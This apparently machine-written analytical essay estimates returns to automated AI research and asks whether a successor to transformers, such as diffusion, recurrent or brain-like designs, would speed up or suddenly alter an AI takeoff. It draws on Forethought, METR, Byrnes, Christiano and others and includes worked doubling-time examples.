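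The best available evidence suggests that productivity rises about 9% per point of model capability. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model available when Claude Code came out in February 2025. The 9% comes from spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research.

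The verdict depends on the inputs, however. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, which would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. They also cite a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting these figures into the condition gives the following totals:

| Reported productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
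|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and both of its inputs are doubtful. The tenfold figure is more recent than the estimate of research effort paired with it here. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower.

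An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

One experiment suggests that running more agents does not help for long. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain by human contributors cost about $2,500. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending.

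Acceleration could also be brief if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient. Total compute falls to 51% of its original level, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Further work on that step would achieve almost nothing until the other one improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing architectures.

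A more alarming paper came out the same month, presented in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. The paper argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on frontier AI, and that the resulting feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or less. According to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by 董静 (2026), the paper uses central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, taken from three areas of AI research. If AI fully automated the work and such returns held up, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

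The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop as it stands, with people still doing much of the research, while the other paper is about what would happen after full automation. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that the second paper also lists hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as things that could stop the loop.

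By the doubling formula, if r is 1.9, the top of that range, a tenfold speed-up takes about 7 doublings of software, a roughly 130-fold improvement. If r is 1.2, the bottom of the range, it takes about 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. In Forethought's model, a millionfold improvement would reach the nearest ceiling, and r would fall below 1 long before that point.

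## How would a crossover change takeoff estimates?

The published estimates of r all come from methods that researchers have already used. A new leading approach could have a higher r, or the same r but a higher starting level. Either would speed up a takeoff, but a higher starting level would have most of its effect on speed immediately, while the effect of a higher r would keep growing.

### Why r for transformers may not carry over

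An estimate of r describes one line of research at one point in its history. Forethought lowers its estimate from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for the progress it expects by 2030. If part of that decline comes from using up the easy improvements to transformers, that part would not apply to a younger approach.

r also depends on how much an approach gains from compute. Forethought starts from an r of 1.4, measured in training efficiency, and doubles it to 2.8. Its reason is that a twofold gain in training efficiency, spent on a larger training run, makes each AI researcher more capable, which it judges to be worth as much as doubling the number of researchers twice. For an approach with a steeper scaling exponent, the same gain might be worth three doublings, and r at this step would be 4.2.

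Takeoff models mostly leave out a crossover. Open Philanthropy's compute-centric framework assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods. Forethought doesn't model a radical change of paradigm either, or the possibility that the current one stops yielding progress. It acknowledges that it therefore underestimates the chance of very fast and very slow outcomes.

A crossover may not call for a faster forecast, because past progress already includes changes of method. The best-known estimate for language models is a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the move from LSTMs to transformers. If researchers keep finding successors about as often as before, the average rate of past progress already accounts for them, and a forecaster who adds extra progress for the next one counts it twice.

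The average includes that change, which accounts for much of it. Gundlach and colleagues traced less than a tenfold gain to the smaller improvements they tested, and estimate that untested ones added less than another tenfold. That leaves at least 220-fold for changes whose benefit grows with compute, mainly the transformer. According to Forethought's note on that study, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the transformer.

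Progress since then, taken alone, looks much slower. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at under tenfold, or about 30% a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has tripled each year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both in logarithms (ln 1.3 / ln 3), gives an r of about 0.24.

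A broader measure of software progress gives a higher estimate of r. Karpathy's small language model nanochat matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 in computing to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and eightfold from better data. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold gain in seven years, which gives an r of about 0.6. Both estimates probably understate r, because much of the research in those years went into improvements they don't measure, such as reasoning.

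An r near 1 may be the average of one very large change and years of much slower progress. That average is a reasonable summary of a long period, but a takeoff might last only a year or two and would probably include either one change as large as the transformer or none. The average would then be too high if no successor arrives and too low if one does.

### A crossover in a worked example

Suppose software follows S ∝ R^r, with r at 0.8 and a first doubling of six months. Compute stays fixed, AI does all the research, and any new approach inherits the whole stock of past research. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last (6 months, then 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 and 12.0), so five doublings take about 43.7 months. Now suppose that a new approach takes the lead after the third doubling, at month 21.6:

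| Change at month 21.6 | Next two doublings (months) | Fifth doubling reached | Total gain 12 months after the change | Total gain 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 12.0 | Month 43.7 | 2.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Software jumps fourfold | 2.5, 3.0 | Month 21.6 | 52-fold | 122-fold |
| r rises to 1.5 | 4.4, 3.5 | Month 29.5 | 12-fold | 262-fold |

**A one-time jump.** With four times as many AI researchers on the same chips, the next doubling takes 2.5 months instead of 10.1. But r is still 0.8, so each later doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. After eight more doublings, which take 40 months in total, the pace is back to one doubling in 10.1 months. The lead lasts much longer. At month 43.7, the software is about 50 times as good as it would have been without the jump. People who follow only the leading products would get no warning, because the fourfold gain arrives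 all at once, but someone who had measured the rival approach at several scales might have seen it coming.

If the crossover permanently raises r from 0.8 to 1.5, cumulative research has to grow only 1.6-fold for software to double, instead of 2.4-fold. The fourth doubling then takes 4.4 months, and each later one takes 21% less time than the one before. The software stays worse than it would be after a fourfold jump for almost 17 months after the change, then pulls ahead. The formula gives infinitely good software by month 43, so it must fail before then. This case gives more warning at the start, but early measurements understate later growth. A forecaster who extrapolated the 4.4-month doubling time would expect a 6.6-fold gain in the first year after the change, when the actual gain would be 12-fold.

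A jump and a rise in r both begin with a sudden fall in the doubling time, so observers can't tell them apart from a single doubling after the crossover. The second doubling takes longer than the first after a jump, and less time after a rise in r. Even with perfect measurements, observers would need about five and a half months to recognise a jump, and by then the software would be 16 times as good as before it. They would need about eight months to recognise a rise in r, and by then the software would be 4 times as good.

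**Higher limits.** A new approach might instead have a higher limit on how far it can improve. In the example based on Forethought's simulation, where the limit was 11 powers of ten away, software doubled about 20 times in the first year. If a new approach moved the limit to 16 powers of ten away, software would double about 25 times in that year. The first seven doublings would still take about two months, but the twentieth would arrive after about 170 days instead of 350. A higher limit makes the fast period longer without changing its start much, so people would have the same warning as before.

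Forethought's limit applies to all software, so a successor to transformers could not raise it. A successor could only get past a lower limit specific to transformers. If transformers reached that limit before a successor overtook them, progress would slow in the meantime. The slowdown would give more warning of a change, but it could also lead people to expect a longer pause than they got.

**Absorption into hybrids.** If developers build the new approach's best idea into transformers, the trend may hardly change, because a steady supply of such improvements produced it. In Bae's tests, the mixed hybrid's advantage was equivalent to roughly a quarter more compute. Adding a 1.25-fold jump to the worked example would move the fifth doubling from month 43.7 to month 36. But this counts the hybrid twice if r was estimated from a period when developers were making many improvements of that size.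 A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes's 2025 essay on sudden takeoff, points out that several recurrent designs match the transformer without going much beyond it, and infers that they share a bottleneck. If so, speed, duration and warning time would all stay about the same.

### Where the example could go wrong

Compute probably won't stay fixed, since companies keep buying chips. More chips would speed up progress in every version of the example, so a change of approach would account for less of the total gain. If a company's compute did stop growing, it could miss an approach that wins only at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most are ones that work best at scale. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model.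 Forethought's note adds that methods that depend on scale could also make forecasts too low, because researchers at 10³² FLOPs may find methods that were useless at 10²⁷.

The assumption that AI does all the research does not hold today. If AI supplied a third of the research labour and people the rest, software that ran four times as many AI researchers would only double total research labour. The new approach might also be worse at research at first, even with a lower loss, because developers would not yet have trained it to work as an agent.

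Even with full automation, four times as many researchers probably wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because they would duplicate some of one another's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. In Forethought's central estimate, multiplying the number of researchers by some factor multiplies the pace by that factor to the power 0.3, so a fourfold increase makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. With the same correction, if r rose to 1.5, each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last, instead of 21%. The worked example is therefore a much better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

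The assumption about inherited research is harder to judge because it could be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects. If only a tenth of past research on AI software is relevant to the newcomer, but the newcomer's software is already as good as the transformer's, then doubling the software takes a tenth as much extra work. At an r of 0.8, the next doubling would take one month instead of ten. But the newcomer might also fail to inherit the benefits of past research, such as post-training recipes and fast code, and would then start from a lower level. Diffusion models inherit most of both, whereas a design that learned without imitating text would inherit much less.

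### Would a successor arrive suddenly?

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* gives the most detailed argument for a very sudden takeoff. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects it to come from AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and it seems to him to use a single general learning method. The instructions for building the cortex fit in a small genome, so he concludes that the method must be fairly simple and that someone could discover it.

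He expects such a system to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it from scratch to human level, using a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Researchers could therefore run many experiments cheaply, and a full training run might take a couple of weeks.

Byrnes also expects little work to remain once the approach does anything impressive. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Once it reached human level, passing it would take only a little more work. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which he converts to between zero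 and two years. His estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself, which would only shorten the period.

In the worked example, this would be an enormous one-time jump. With a thousandfold gain, the formula would put the next doubling about seven hours away, far less time than a training run takes, so the example can't be used to predict what would happen. A developer would also have almost no warning, because the approach would look useless until shortly before it became dangerous. Governments that monitor large data centres might not detect it at all.

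Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the opposite view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He summarizes his reasoning in *Arguments about fast takeoff*: a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. So weaker AI should have transformed the world before anyone builds AGI. He makes this testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

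Christiano applies the same reasoning to other arguments for a sudden change. If AGI improves itself, a worse version will already have been improving itself more slowly. If scaling up a model produces a jump, someone will have trained a smaller one first. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a major exception to the general pattern, but sees no comparably strong reason to expect one for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so the two sides are closer than this suggests.

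Byrnes replies that takeoff would be slow only if some bottleneck let the new approach do impressive work but kept it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one.

Takeoff could plausibly be slower if the first brain-like systems used compute inefficiently. Forethought cites an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs. If the first brain-like system needed 1,000 times that, only large companies could train it, and they would have to make it much more efficient before they could run experiments that use little compute or train much better versions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay also expects slower gains beyond human level, with ten times the compute adding about 1.2 standard deviations of ability near the level of top people. At that rate, reaching three standard deviations above the best human would take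 about 300 times as much effective compute. If training efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, that is about four years of human-paced research on fixed hardware. AI researchers would shorten that, but zero to two years no longer looks like the natural guess for takeoff.

Christiano's argument also has a gap when a trailing approach overtakes a strong incumbent. A slightly worse brain-like system would have little effect on the world if transformers did the same work better. Nobody would pay for it, and few people would notice it improving. Byrnes likewise says that a new paradigm will struggle for attention until it can do things language models can't. But the shock would be smaller if transformers were already doing much of the world's intellectual work, because the successor would arrive in a world that AI had already changed. That is closer to what Christiano predicts.

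How disruptive a crossover would be depends heavily on how good transformers are at the time. Byrnes expects them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like programming software. He wrote that in 2025, and AI agents have since designed and tested recurrent layers for Liu and colleagues, with people only setting up the search. The gains were small, but that is already more than a programming tool does.

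Scott Alexander takes a position between these two in Astral Codex Ten. In his view, a laboratory could use existing chips to scale up a successor immediately, but progress would continue at the same rate from where language models stopped.

At the estimated growth in training compute of 4.1-fold a year, going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOPs takes almost ten years. A laboratory that already owned the chips could scale a new design over the same range in as many training runs as it needed to find the design's problems. This would remove a long delay and most of the warning that people had with the transformer.

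Alexander's claim about the rate of progress is weaker. Laboratories will probably switch only when a newcomer roughly matches their existing models, which supports the claim that it would start where language models stopped. But the timing of the switch doesn't determine the rate afterwards, and the rate changed when transformers replaced LSTMs. On the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. Any such difference would also appear sooner with existing compute, because a newcomer with a steeper scaling curve could go from a small test to frontier scale in months, and its advantage would grow at each step. Alexander's two claims can both be true only if the successor gains about as much from compute as transformers do.

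### What could delay the switch

A new approach usually starts with slow code. Byrnes estimates that careful engineering can make an early, careless implementation up to 20 times as fast, and that a threefold gain may remain even many months later. If a new approach needed a quarter of the operations of a well-engineered transformer but took 20 times as long to run each one, it would take five times as long to train. A crossover in FLOPs would then come before a crossover in time or cost. AI coding agents may shorten this delay considerably, because it is easy to check whether code runs faster.

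Tuning is harder to speed up, because some mistakes appear only in large runs. Byrnes suggests that developers took until 2022 to correct the balance between model size and the amount of training text partly because the error mattered little at small scale and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. A successor could have similar errors and would also need its own post-training recipes.

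Poor tuning matters less if the successor's advantage is large. Forethought's note describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had discovered the transformer. In that world, a badly built transformer would still easily beat an LSTM at 2026 levels of compute, with perhaps a 100-fold advantage instead of 1,000-fold. Engineering delays could therefore hide a fourfold gain for a year or more, but hardly a hundredfold one.

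Developers would also have to train the new model from scratch, unless they were converting a transformer to diffusion, because they generally can't reuse parameters from a different kind of network. Forethought tested a version of its simulation in which part of each software gain goes into shorter training runs. This barely changed the results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57% with retraining included and 56% without it. But that version models a continuing series of training runs, not a switch to a network nobody has trained at full scale.

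If the switch in the worked example takes six months, during which the old software keeps improving, the fourfold jump brings the fifth doubling at month 27.6 instead of 21.6, and the rise in r brings it at month 34.1 instead of 29.5. Both are still well before month 43.7. A company that moved its researchers to the new approach early would lose more time, because progress on the old one would slow during the wait.

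### What the known candidates could change

Diffusion and recurrent models mainly reduce the compute or time needed to run a model. This would still affect takeoff, because the same chips could run more AI researchers. The effect would be a one-time jump in the pace of AI progress, smaller than the savings suggest. On long texts, Mamba-3 generated text about seven times as fast as a transformer. If that allowed seven times as many AI researchers, Forethought's central estimate implies that AI progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because poor recall would hold back a pure recurrent model on large programs, and a hybrid gives up part of the saving.

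The effect of a switch to diffusion depends on whether the saving goes into running more AI researchers or faster ones. Forethought estimates that 30 times as many AI researchers would speed up progress 2.8-fold, while having them think 30 times as fast would speed it up 5.5-fold. Faster thinking avoids some of the duplicated work. A diffusion model that wrote 2.5 times as fast could therefore speed up research about 1.6-fold. But most of diffusion's speed advantage disappears in large batches, which a company would fill if it ran thousands of AI researchers on each group of chips.

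A steeper gain from compute would be the clearest route to a higher r, but neither approach has shown one. Hybrids, proof checkers and other symbolic tools look most like absorption. A checker could raise r in the parts of AI research where a program can verify the answer, such as making code faster, but language-model agents already use such tools there. Proofs can't replace the experiments that most ideas about training still need.

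World models' effect on takeoff estimates is the hardest to predict. If text limits what transformers can learn, a system that learns from its own actions could have a higher limit, and it might also have a different r. Nobody has measured either. Handling objects better would do little for software research, which consists mostly of writing code and running experiments, so any effect on the feedback loop would have to come from a more general improvement in learning. World models trained for a single game or robot don't test whether such an improvement would occur.

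A design that nobody has built could produce any of these changes, and Byrnes's scenario depends on such a design. Among the approaches that people can test today, the best-supported effect is a one-time increase in research speed of less than twofold, because the models would be cheaper or faster to run. Forethought's estimates of the initial boost from automating research range from 2-fold to 32-fold, so a change of this size would be small compared with that uncertainty.
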